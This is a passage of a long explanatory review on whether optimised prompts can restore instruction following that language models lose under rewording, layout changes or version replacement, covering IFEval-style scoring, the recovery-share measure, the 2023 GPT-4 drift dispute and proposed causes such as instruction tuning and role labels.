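# Can better prompts restore instruction following that a language model loses to changes in wording, layout or version?

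## What counts as a surface change, and what counts as recovery?

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models with further training in carrying out requests. A prompt is the text the model takes as input, and *instruction following* means carrying out the request in the prompt, including any limits on the answer's form, length and content. A model may follow an instruction in one wording but not in another that means the same, and a prompt that has worked for a year may start to fail when a new version of the model replaces the old one. One remedy is *prompt optimisation*, an automatic search for a prompt that scores higher on a set of example tasks. The search either rewrites the words or trains a short prefix of input vectors that nobody can read as words. The model's weights, the learned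 numbers that determine its output, stay fixed.

To judge whether better prompts restore instruction following, we need to know what was lost, and that requires some background on how language models learn to follow instructions.

### From text predictor to chat-tuned model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text, much of it from the web. This objective does not reward answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training (Lambert, 2025), gives the example of the question "What is the capital of France?" A pretrained model may well continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, as if completing a quiz, whereas an instruction-tuned model replies that it is Paris. *Instruction tuning* continues the training on pairs of requests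 and good responses. The model still predicts the next token, but training counts only its errors on the response, so it learns to answer requests rather than imitate the people making them.

The best-known early method is OpenAI's, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked different outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model to predict these rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs that the second model scored highly. People preferred the output of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

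One comparison in that paper bears on prompt repair. People preferred the tuned model to plain GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with worked examples, to make it better at following instructions, the figure fell to 71%. The better prompt closed part of the gap that instruction tuning had opened, but 71% is still well above the 50% that would mean parity.

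Training recipes have since grown much larger. Lambert describes an open recipe that uses about a million examples for instruction tuning, then a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A model trained by such a process is a *chat-tuned model*.

### What the model receives

Before a chat-tuned model receives a conversation, software wraps each message in a *chat template*, the fixed text and special tokens that mark who is speaking, and joins the messages into one sequence. There are traditionally three roles. The *system prompt* comes first and holds standing instructions, usually from the developer and hidden from the user. The *user message* holds the request, and the assistant's turns hold the model's answers. In Lambert's example, the system prompt tells the model to talk like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can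 eat in one sitting. The model receives the pirate instruction and then the question, each between an opening and a closing marker, followed by a marker that opens the assistant's turn. It then generates text until it produces a closing marker.

A language model receives wording, layout, role labels and content as one sequence of tokens. Chat templates differ between model families, so the same exchange becomes a different sequence in each. A developer who moves a rule from the system prompt to the user message also changes the sequence, even though the request stays the same.

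*Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) divides a prompt into instructions (including the system prompt), optional worked examples, and the user's query. An optimiser can revise the instructions and examples, but not the query, which the user writes.

### Scoring by program

People can disagree about whether a response has "a funny tone", so an instruction like that is poorly suited to measuring small losses. Researchers therefore often use *verifiable instructions*, where a program can check whether a response follows them. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard set, IFEval, which has 541 prompts and 25 kinds of instruction. These include writing a minimum number of words, using an exact number of bullet points, answering entirely in capitals, avoiding commas, and giving the output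 in JSON, a structured data format.

IFEval scores responses in two ways, strict and loose. Strict scoring tests the response as written, which produces some false failures. For example, if the instruction is to end an email with a set postscript, a model may put the postscript in bold, and the asterisks that mark bold type then prevent an exact match. Loose scoring allows for this by testing eight versions of the response, made by removing the asterisks, the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:") and the last line in every combination, including none of them. The response passes the instruction if any version does. This produces some false passes, since a response that breaks a word limit may meet it once a line is removed.

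Accuracy can also be measured as either the share of individual instructions that the model followed or the share of prompts in which it followed every instruction. For GPT-4 in late 2023, strict accuracy was 83.6% by instruction and 76.9% by prompt, while loose accuracy by prompt was 79.3%. Comparing scores calculated in different ways can show a loss of several points when the model's behaviour hasn't changed, or hide a loss that did occur.

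A second language model used as a judge, the obvious alternative to a program, can be much less accurate. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites a test by Harada and colleagues with ten instructions per prompt, in which a judge model rated 65.7% of answers as fully compliant and a program rated 21.3% as fully compliant. Programs also miss some failures, since a check for a 400-word answer would accept 400 words of nonsense.

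Zhou and colleagues varied the phrasing of instructions across the set because a model might be good at a certain phrasing and not at the instruction itself. But each of the 541 prompts has only one wording, so a high score doesn't rule out that possibility.

### Rewording, a new model, and a longer list of demands

Three quite different events can make a working prompt fail, and discussions of prompt sensitivity tend to run them together.

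A *surface change* alters the wording, layout, order or role labels of a prompt without changing the meaning of the request. For example, *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewords an IFEval prompt for a blog post of at least 400 words on the best way to sleep well at night. The new version is for a blog-style article of at least 400 words on the best strategies for getting a good night's sleep. The meaning shifts slightly, from one way to several strategies, but the program still checks for the same 400-word minimum.

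The same authors also build variants that look like surface changes but change the task. One asks for around 450 words, which is a different and harder target. Another keeps the 400 words but also asks for plain text with a single blank line between paragraphs. Their benchmark has three variants of each type for every original prompt, so a drop in its overall score mixes sensitivity to wording with the effect of changing the task.

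In a *model replacement*, the prompt stays the same and the model behind it changes. Companies often have no choice. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), an account of one firm's practice, puts the cycle of withdrawal and migration at roughly twelve months. In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe a case at Tursio, which sells a search tool for company databases. One of its prompts told the model to extract from a user's question the conditions that narrow a database query. With the same prompts, the application passed all of its tests on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview.

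Some of those failures may not have been failures to follow instructions. OpenAI warned in its guide to GPT-4.1 that the model follows explicit instructions more closely than its predecessors and infers implicit rules less strongly. Several of Tursio's failures fit that description, with the new model leaving out a sort order that the question implied but did not state. The old prompt had never asked for such inferences, but the old model made them anyway, and the developers had come to depend on them.

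*Added instructions* differ from surface changes because they make the task harder. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, put between one and twenty checkable instructions into a single prompt, and compliance fell steeply as the number rose. Some of the fall was inevitable, because 15 of the 231 possible pairs of instructions in their pool were contradictory. For example, a response cannot be valid JSON and also carry markdown headers, or have at most 50 words and at least 150. Kutomanov treats the number of instructions as a load, and reviews an experiment by Eliav in which the number mattered far more than the presentation. At 80 rules, almost every answer broke at least one, whatever the format of the list and wherever it stood in the prompt. Rewriting a prompt may well help a model follow many instructions, but that does not count as recovery from a surface change.

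### The recovery share

The natural measure of a repair is the part of the lost score that it brings back:

recovery share = (score after repair − score after the change) ÷ (score before the change − score after the change)

Suppose a model follows 90% of instructions in their original wording and 60% after a rewording, and an optimised prompt raises that to 75%. The model lost 30 percentage points and the prompt restored 15 of them, so the recovery share is 15/30, or 0.5. The share is 0 if the prompt restores nothing, 1 if it restores the whole loss, and negative if the model follows even fewer instructions than before.

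Other machine learning papers have used the same ratio. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) uses it to measure how much of a strong model's potential is retained when a weaker model trains it. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) apply it to the accuracy that models lose when irrelevant text precedes a question. They recovered 57% of the loss on average by blocking about ten of a model's internal attention components from reading that text.

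The recovery share is unreliable when the original loss is small. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) points out that a very small denominator turns tiny differences into enormous percentages. If the score falls from 90 to 89 and a repair lifts it to 91, the recovery share is 2, or 200%, but the change may be noise. The share needs to be reported with the size of the original loss, and it is undefined when there was no loss.

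Tursio's case shows how much a recovery share can leave out. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote their prompts with explicit formatting rules and worked examples, and GPT-4.1 then passed every test. The recovery share was 1, but the loss was only two points. Their procedure also repeats the rewriting until all the tests pass, so the perfect score is weak evidence about questions outside the test suite, as they acknowledge.

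The score after repair has to come from a *held-out test*, a set of examples that played no part in the optimisation. An optimiser tries many prompts and keeps the one that does best on the examples it is given, and some of that prompt's advantage comes from luck or from fitting the quirks of those examples. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 revise prompts for two smaller models on five benchmarks. Across the 17 runs that ended with a changed prompt, accuracy rose by 7.9 points on the examples that guided the choice of prompt and by 5.2 points on held-out ones. In three runs, it rose on the guiding examples but fell on the held-out ones. The test sets had only 30 to 66 questions each, so single results deserve little weight. In a separate check, accuracy reached 95.3% when the optimiser had access to the test questions and 73.4% when it did not.

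If the 15-point repair in the invented example was measured on the examples used for tuning, and it shrank on new examples in the same proportion that Mitra and Mahmud found, the recovery share would fall from 0.5 to about 0.33.

Suppose the optimised prompt scores 93 on held-out data, above the original 90, which makes the recovery share 1.1. This doesn't prove that the repair restored everything, because the original prompt was probably never the best one available. Sadjoli and colleagues optimised prompts for five models on eight benchmarks where nothing had gone wrong beforehand, and the best score rose on every benchmark, so a rise after optimisation doesn't prove an earlier loss. It is fairer to run the same optimiser on the original wording as well. If that raises the original prompt's score from 90 to 97, the repaired prompt, at 93, is still four points behind. Replacing the model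 makes the problem worse, because the new model may be more capable, and its score under a good prompt can pass the old model's for reasons unrelated to repair.

### Was the ability ever gone?

If a new prompt restores the whole score and the recovery is measured correctly, it is still an open question whether the model ever lost the ability, since its weights were the same when it failed and when it succeeded.

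When a model stops following an instruction after a pure surface change, it may still be able to produce the right response, but the new wording fails to elicit it. This explanation fits what Lambert calls the elicitation view, which holds that training after pretraining mostly extracts abilities the model already has. Lambert thinks the view is right for light training but not for the compute-heavy reinforcement learning behind the strongest current models.

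What counts as recovery also depends on what the new prompt contains. If a prompt that only rephrases the request restores performance, that is good evidence that the model already had the ability. Tursio's new prompt also told the model to infer columns that the question left implicit and gave worked examples of how to do it. Some of the recovered performance may have come from this added information. The weights had changed too, so the recovery shows what GPT-4.1 can do with full instructions, but not that it kept a habit of GPT-4's.

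A model may also be able to do a task but fail to do it when asked. Ouyang and colleagues found that the original GPT-3 could answer questions about computer code with a careful enough prompt, but usually did not follow plain instructions to do so.

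## How much instruction following is lost, and how much of that is a scoring error?

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts and found that the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, differed by up to 76 percentage points between layouts with the same meaning. Later work has mostly found that rewording has a much smaller effect on the average accuracy of strong chat-tuned models. But it has also found that many individual requests still succeed in one wording and fail in another, and that the size of the measured loss depends heavily on how researchers score the responses.

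The 76 points are an extreme case. Sclar and colleagues built FormatSpread, a tool that generates layouts from a grammar that varies the punctuation after a label such as "Passage", the spacing, the capitals and the numbering of options. It then measures the *spread*, the gap in accuracy between the best layout and the worst. With ten random layouts for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, the median spread was 7.5 points. The spread persisted with larger models, more worked examples and instruction tuning. For GPT-3.5, the only commercial chat model in the study, Sclar and colleagues compared 320 layouts per task. Trying every layout on every question would have cost too much, so FormatSpread keeps a running estimate of each layout's accuracy and tests mostly the likely best layouts, then the likely worst. The median spread was 6.4 points and the largest was 56. A developer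 who picks one layout at random would typically lose much less than the gap between the best and worst of 320.

The scoring method made a large difference in this study. Sclar and colleagues mostly used *probability ranking*, which counts a question as correct if the model gives the right answer a higher probability than any other valid answer. They also tried *exact prefix matching*, in which the model writes freely and its output has to begin with the right answer. With this method, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model, perhaps partly because many outputs matched no valid answer.

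In one task, the model has to decide whether a passage concerns gender, profession, race or religion. Under probability ranking, accuracy was 4.3% when the labels "passage" and "answer" had colons after them and 82.6% when they did not. Under prefix matching, accuracy was 61.2% with colons and 33.2% without. Because the better layout depends on the scoring method, neither gap cleanly measures how much ability the model lost.

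### Ten versions of each prompt

Sclar and colleagues mostly tested models without chat tuning, on tasks where the answer is a label, whereas Dong and colleagues tested instruction following directly. Their benchmark, IFEval++, has ten versions of each IFEval prompt: the original, three rephrasings, three with a compatible extra instruction, and three with an altered requirement or task. The scoring program doesn't check the extra instructions, only the original requirements, so the extra instructions are only a distraction.

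A language model wrote the variants, and some were bound to be faulty, with limits that contradict each other or a scoring program that tests for something the prompt doesn't request. A model that fails such a case hasn't failed to follow an instruction. Dong and colleagues therefore had GPT-5-mini screen every variant, and they included the scoring program's code in its prompt. The screening caught 898 of 900 errors that they had planted, and 2,997 of 3,000 in a second trial. They also found faults in IFEval itself, which they corrected before the main tests. One prompt asked for the letter "o" at least six times, while the program tested for fewer than six. Another asked the model to repeat a sentence that contained commas and also to avoid commas.

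They then ran 46 models, 20 of them proprietary. Their measure is *reliable@k*, the share of test cases in which a model passes all k related versions of a prompt. These are the results for four of the models, in per cent:

| Model | Original prompt only | Original and three rephrasings | Original and three with a distraction | Original and three with an altered requirement or task | All ten versions |
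|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

GPT-5 was the most reliable of the 46 models, but its score fell from 95.9% to 78.4%. The score of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, fell by 61.8% in relative terms.

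Only the rephrasings are surface changes, and strong models handle them well. GPT-5 passed the original prompt but failed at least one of the three rephrasings in 5.5% of cases, and Llama-3.3-70B did so in 3.2%. GPT-5 lost 9.4 points to the distractions and 7.2 to the altered requirements, while Llama-3.3-70B lost 12.1 and 11.5. Weak models handle rephrasing worse, and Qwen3-0.6B lost 16.6 points to it alone.

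GPT-5's average accuracy may not have fallen at all, even though its score drops from 95.9% to 78.4% under reliable@10. That metric counts a case only if the model passes all ten versions, so one failure in ten counts the same as ten failures. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each version, independently of the others, it would pass all ten in 0.959^10, or about 66%, of cases. It did better than that, which suggests that its failures cluster on the same cases. A model with an independent 97.6% chance of passing each version would score 0.976^10, or about 78%, which is close to GPT-5's score even though 97.6% is higher than 95.9%.

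The results by type of instruction show the same clustering. When asked to answer entirely in capitals, GPT-5 passed 80.4% of the prompt versions, but it passed all ten versions in only 44.0% of cases. If its failures had been independent, the second figure would have been 11%. (Dong and colleagues call the first figure standard accuracy, but it must be an average over the ten versions, because scoring one prompt for each of the 25 cases could only give multiples of 4%.) Across six strong models, the capitals instruction had the largest gap between the two measures, at 41 points, followed by JSON output at 36. The smallest gap was 3 points, for giving the answer a title.

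Some of the drop would occur even if the prompt stayed the same. Dong and colleagues gave four models the original prompt ten times, with random sampling. Llama-3.3-70B passed all ten times in 85.6% of cases, compared with 92.1% for a single run and 71.0% for ten different versions of the prompt. For the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the three figures were 53.0%, 73.0% and 34.8%. So about a third of Llama's drop, and half of Qwen's, also appears when an identical prompt is repeated. The comparison is rough, because in the main test the models always picked the most probable next token, which leaves little room for chance. But it shows that requiring ten passes out of ten heavily penalizes cases that a model only just passes.

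They also tested a simple repair, a system prompt that encourages the model to follow instructions well, but it did not improve reliability. System prompts that gave the model an unrelated persona lowered reliable@10 by up to 8.2 points.

### The case for a scoring error

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring rather than the models. They tested four small open models, as well as GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks of knowledge, reading and reasoning. They put each question into twelve templates that differed in wording and answer format.

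Where they could, they scored the models both rigidly and leniently. For rigid scoring, they used probability ranking on multiple-choice questions and, on most of the others, a program that extracts an answer and compares it with the correct one. For lenient scoring, they gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and had it judge whether the response matched the correct answer in meaning.

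On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of the open model Gemma-2 had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across the twelve templates under rigid scoring, but only 0.5 points with the judge. The ranking of the four open models also became much more consistent, as the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

A likely reason is that probability ranking ignores what the model would write. If a template makes the model likely to begin with "The correct answer is", the bare option letters all have low probabilities, and ranking them may poorly predict the answer it would have given. This is a serious problem for the early results because Sclar and colleagues got most of their figures from probability ranking.

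A judge model isn't always necessary. For MATH, a set of mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used a scoring program that simplifies expressions and recognises equivalent ones, and the rankings were as steady with the program as with the judge (a correlation of 0.96 for both). The problem seems to be limited to crude scoring programs. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the judge helped less. It raised the correlation for the four open models from 0.15 to only 0.50, so the template still had considerable influence on how the models ranked.

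The human check in the same paper weakens the conclusion further. Annotators marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, in all twelve templates. The verdict was the same in every template for 73% of the questions, ranging from 52% on GPQA Diamond to 88% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. For the other 27%, the answer was right in some templates and wrong in others, though Hua and colleagues take the overall result as evidence of stability. Chance is unlikely to explain these differences, because the models always picked the most probable next token.

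Gemma-2's results on ARC-Challenge show how both findings can be true. The annotators' verdict changed with the template on 7 of the 50 questions, but the judged accuracy moved by only about half a point. A template that loses some questions gains others, so the changes largely cancel in the average. Hua and colleagues' count is also all-or-nothing, so a single odd result in twelve is enough to break the agreement. Still, a user who sends a request once, in one wording, gets one of those answers rather than the average.

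### Averages on newer models

Tests on newer models show a similar pattern of stable averages and unstable answers. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answer. For each category of change, it reports the drop in accuracy under the most damaging version. Paraphrases lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by only 0.4 points, and none of the six open models lost more than 1.2. GPT-5 lost 5.7 points, though it ran with minimal reasoning. Typos, extra spaces and other damage to individual words lowered accuracy by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 9.3 for GPT-5, and between 7.1 and 9.4 for the open models. The paraphrases may have been unusually easy, because GPT-4o wrote them and may have tidied up the questions.

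Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in right and wrong answers comes from the prompt. They split the total variance into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The first part is large when some questions are consistently easy for the model and others consistently hard. The second is large when the model answers the same question correctly in one version and incorrectly in another. The second part made up roughly half of the total for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial models.

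The prompt can account for half of the variance in a model's results even when the model gets most questions right every time. For example, a model might get 80% of the questions right in every version of the prompt, and each of the other 20% right in half of the versions. Its accuracy would be 90%, and its total variance would be 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Changes in the prompt would contribute 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 56% of the total. Romanou and colleagues also point out that their estimate is an upper bound, because they ran each version only once and could not separate the effect of the prompt from randomness in the output.

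Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step before answering reduced its average drop under the most damaging word-level changes only slightly, from 2.79 points to 2.38.

### When the form is the task

Lenient scoring suits a test of knowledge. If a prompt asks for the letter of the right answer and the model writes a paragraph that ends with the right choice, it knew the answer, and a judge should mark it correct. But the model also ignored an instruction about form, which a judge that scores only meaning can't detect. Instructions such as "at least 400 words" or "entirely in capitals" are only about form, so lenient scoring would ignore what the test should measure. The results of Hua and colleagues therefore don't carry over to IFEval++, where a program checks whether the response follows the instructions.

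Judge models can also be sensitive to wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the instructions given to judges in four ways that human annotators considered largely equivalent, and found low agreement between the verdicts. Hua and colleagues got nearly identical scores on ARC-Challenge from two judges, but those judges had the correct answer to compare with, which makes judging much easier.

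The cleanest test of a pure surface change comes from Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*. They wrote 100 short factual requests, each of which required an answer of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The request, the number and the scoring program stayed fixed, and only the sentence that stated the limit changed. They tested thirteen models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 (with reasoning switched off), and ran each prompt three times. The main results leave out two Gemini models that almost never passed in any wording. For the other eleven, the share of answers with exactly the right number of words was:

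| Wording of the limit | Answers that met it |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |

A further experiment tested more wordings. With the worst, "Use no word count except N", the share was 18.7%, compared with 49.2% for the plain instruction, a loss of 30.5 points even though the requirement was the same.

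These sentences are odd, but the models did worse even on one that people understood. Zhan and colleagues asked five annotators whether each wording required exactly N words. All five said yes for both the plain instruction and "Your answer should have no length other than N words", but the models met the limit 12.2 points less often with the second wording.

Ordinary rewording can cause the problem too, not just odd negative phrasing. When nine of the models received "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" instead of the plain instruction, the share fell from 54.9% to 36.7%, almost as low as the 33.8% with the "avoid" wording.

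This loss does not seem to be only a scoring error, because after the rewording the models missed by more words as well as more often. The scoring program counts every word in the output, including any heading, and fails an answer that is even one word too long. A little tolerance would remove the loss if the rewording had only turned exact answers into near misses. But the average error over all the answers rose from 0.71 words under the plain instruction to 2.96 under "Avoid using any number of words other than N". Dividing by the share of answers that failed gives an average miss of about 1.4 words in the first case and 4.2 in the second.

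Zhan and colleagues also ran a version that accepted any length from 8 to 12 words. Six models met this limit 89.4% of the time with a plain instruction and 80.6% with an "avoid" wording, so the wider target reduced the loss but didn't remove it. When the same models had to use a keyword exactly once, they succeeded 77.4% of the time with the plain instruction and 44.3% with the "avoid" wording. The most common failure was leaving the word out.

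Their test of JSON output is harder to interpret. The "avoid" wording did best, at 20.6%, and the plain instruction did worst, at 13.1%. In nearly all the failures, the scoring program could not read the output as JSON. It allowed nothing around the JSON, so formatting marks around a valid answer would make it fail. The low scores may therefore reflect extra formatting more than an inability to produce JSON.

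The wording also affected which model looked best. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first under the plain instruction and fifth under "Use no word count except N". Between those two wordings, 24.1% of the model pairs with a clear order swapped places.

### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

A public dispute about a change of model version also centred on scoring. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, sent the same prompts to the March and June versions of GPT-4. Many readers took the results as proof that the model had got worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that the paper showed a change in behaviour and no loss of capability.

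Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 fifty easy programming problems, asked for only the code, and pasted each output into a website that runs and tests code. The March version passed on 52% of the problems and the June version on 10%. But the June version had started putting three backticks before and after its code, which make it display neatly in a chat window but are not valid code. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that nobody had checked whether the code between the backticks was correct. In a revised version of the paper, Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code and tested again. The March score stayed at 52%, and the June score rose to 70%.

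The June version wrote better code than its predecessor but was worse at following the instruction to give only the code. Stripping the backticks from the output has a recovery share of (70 − 10) ÷ (52 − 10), or 1.43, with no change to the prompt or the model. A new prompt that got the model to drop the backticks could score just as well, but it would not have restored an ability to program. The original loss was still real, because the prompt had asked for code only and any software that ran the output directly would have stopped working.

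The other famous result came from a test on prime numbers. In the first version of the paper, every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 numbers that were not prime and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime". They concluded that both versions were equally bad at the task.

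Chen and colleagues then repeated the test with 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, and accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The two findings probably differ because the teams chose their composite numbers differently. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many were even or ended in 5, and the March version could recognise those as composite.

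Accuracy also fell partly because the June version usually ignored the prompt's instruction to think step by step and gave just an answer, averaging about four characters. The instruction raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, but the June version's accuracy was 51% with or without it.

The revised paper also tests simple instructions on their own. When the prompt asked for "yes" or "no" in square brackets, the March version complied 99.5% of the time and the June version 0.5%. In the example that Chen and colleagues give, the June version put its answer in brackets but capitalized the first letter. A program that ignored capitals would have accepted that answer, and possibly most of the others. But when the prompt told the model not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model", compliance fell from 74% to 19%, and a scoring error can't explain that drop because the forbidden words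 were in the output.

A change of version can also improve results. One of the tests used a standard software agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia and requires the model to write its actions in a fixed format. GPT-4's score on this test rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In one example, the March version found the right answer but did not write it in the required format, and the software reported an error.

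OpenAI acknowledged in July 2023 that performance might have got worse on some tasks even though most of its measures had improved, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that when a user's prompt stops working, the effect on them can be much the same as if the model had lost the ability. In a summary that October, they wrote that there was no evidence that capability had declined, but that eliciting it now took slightly different prompts (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023).

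## Why does a change that keeps the meaning change the response?

When a model has an ability but a reworded prompt fails to elicit it, the cause must lie in how the model processes the new wording. Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one may contribute to the same failure. Some of them imply that another wording would work, while others imply a problem that rewording can't fix.

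### What instruction tuning leaves out

Instruction tuning is an obvious possible cause, because its data usually contain a given request in only one or a few phrasings, inside one chat template. A model could learn to respond well to those phrasings without learning to respond the same way to others that mean the same thing.

To test whether tuning makes models more sensitive, researchers need a measure of sensitivity. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, proposed one based on probabilities. They give a model a set of prompts with the same intent and collect its response to each. Then they calculate how much the probability of each response changes when another prompt from the set replaces the one that produced it:

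sensitivity = average of |log P(response | other prompt) − log P(response | own prompt)| ÷ number of tokens in the response

The average covers every response and every other prompt in the set, and the index, POSIX, is the mean over many sets. Suppose a ten-token response has a log probability of −5 after its own prompt and −9 after a rewording. The difference is 4, or 0.4 per token, so a typical token is about 1.5 times as probable after the original prompt as after the rewording. An index of 0 would mean that the wording made no difference.

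POSIX measures how steady a model is, not how well it follows instructions, because it doesn't depend on whether the response is right. It can therefore detect when a model gives a different wrong answer to every wording, which accuracy would miss. But it can also rise when all the responses are identical, if the model is more confident after some wordings than others.

Chatterjee and colleagues compared four open models with their chat-tuned versions, using 60 variants of each prompt. These are the averages for open-ended requests:

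| Model | Paraphrases, base model | Paraphrases, chat version | Templates, base model | Templates, chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

Every chat version was more sensitive to paraphrases than its base model, but none was more sensitive to template changes. Results were mixed on multiple-choice questions.

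In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, the same group (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) then varied how much errors on the prompt and the response count during tuning. They tuned five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets, trying 35 combinations of the two weights. Conventional tuning gives response errors a weight of 1 and prompt errors a weight of 0. That combination gave the lowest POSIX in only one of the 15 pairs of model and dataset. This is weaker evidence against conventional tuning than it may seem, because if all 35 combinations were equally good, each would come first in fewer than one of the 15 pairs on average.

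Two other results are better evidence. Conventionally tuned models were often more sensitive than the untuned model they started from, and for Llama-3-8B this held on all three datasets. Lower weights on the response also consistently reduced sensitivity. Chatterjee and colleagues found that conventional tuning left the token probabilities of the responses almost unchanged in two of three models but lowered those of the prompts. They suspect that a model that predicts prompts badly also understands them less well, but did not test this directly.

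Dong and colleagues made a small model more reliable by training it further on reworded prompts, which also fits the idea that ordinary tuning data are too narrow. But tuning can't be the only cause, because the base models in the table are sensitive too, and Sclar and colleagues found their largest gaps between layouts in models most of which had no chat tuning.

### Who is speaking

Tuning also teaches a model what the role labels in the chat template mean, and this can affect how it uses the text between them. *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) tested whether eight open models could retrieve one sentence hidden in a long irrelevant text. Most of the tuned models did worse than their pretrained versions. Without the chat template, the tuned models recovered, and some did better than the pretrained ones, so they still had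 the ability but the template was keeping them from using it.

Their explanation is a shift in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes when the model computes the next one. With the template, attention shifted from the user's text to the assistant's own text. The models may have learned this from tuning examples that they could answer from memory, without using the supplied text.

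To check, Wang and colleagues artificially raised the attention on the user's text. Llama-2-13B-Chat had retrieved 95.8% of the keywords without the template and 92.1% with it. The adjustment raised the score with the template to 93.8%, recovering about 45% of the loss. On a test that also required arithmetic, it slightly lowered the score. Llama-3 and Gemma-2 showed the same shift in attention but made no errors on texts under 4,000 tokens, so the shift alone doesn't make a model fail.

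A more recent experiment isolates the effect of the role label. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and kept the problems where the model carried on without correcting it. They then told the model to audit its reasoning and name any wrong result. In some conditions they also repeated the wrong step, byte for byte, as a user message, as tool output, or as a system message marked as memory. They used a judge model to check whether the response named the error.

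Llama-3.3-70B named the error in none of 30 arithmetic problems when given the audit instruction alone. It named the error in 60% of them when the wrong step also appeared as a user message, and in 86.7% when the step appeared as memory. Chen and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and subject. In ten of them, at least one label produced a significant gain, and these gains ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points.

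Repetition seems to explain little of the effect. The relabelled prompts contain the wrong step twice, but a second copy inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 6.7 points. Further controls on Qwen2.5-72B tested the label separately from the punctuation around it. The rate was 16.7% with the audit alone, 40% when a meaningless tag enclosed the second copy, and 70% when the copy was in the system message marked as memory. Setting the claim apart from the surrounding text therefore accounts for almost half of the gain. A nonsense word also worked less well than "memory" in the system message, so the label's wording matters as well as the role.

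The equation 5 × 16 = 96 is wrong whoever wrote it, though authorship is sometimes relevant to how a model should treat a claim. Chen and colleagues think that tuning gives models much practice responding to other people's claims and little practice rejecting a specific statement of their own. They did not find the mechanism inside the model, and a probe of its final layer could not predict which errors the model would name.

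The models often recalculated the step silently and reached the right final answer, so relabelling made little difference to their final accuracy. But they had failed to follow the instruction to identify the error.

### Similar meanings, distant vectors

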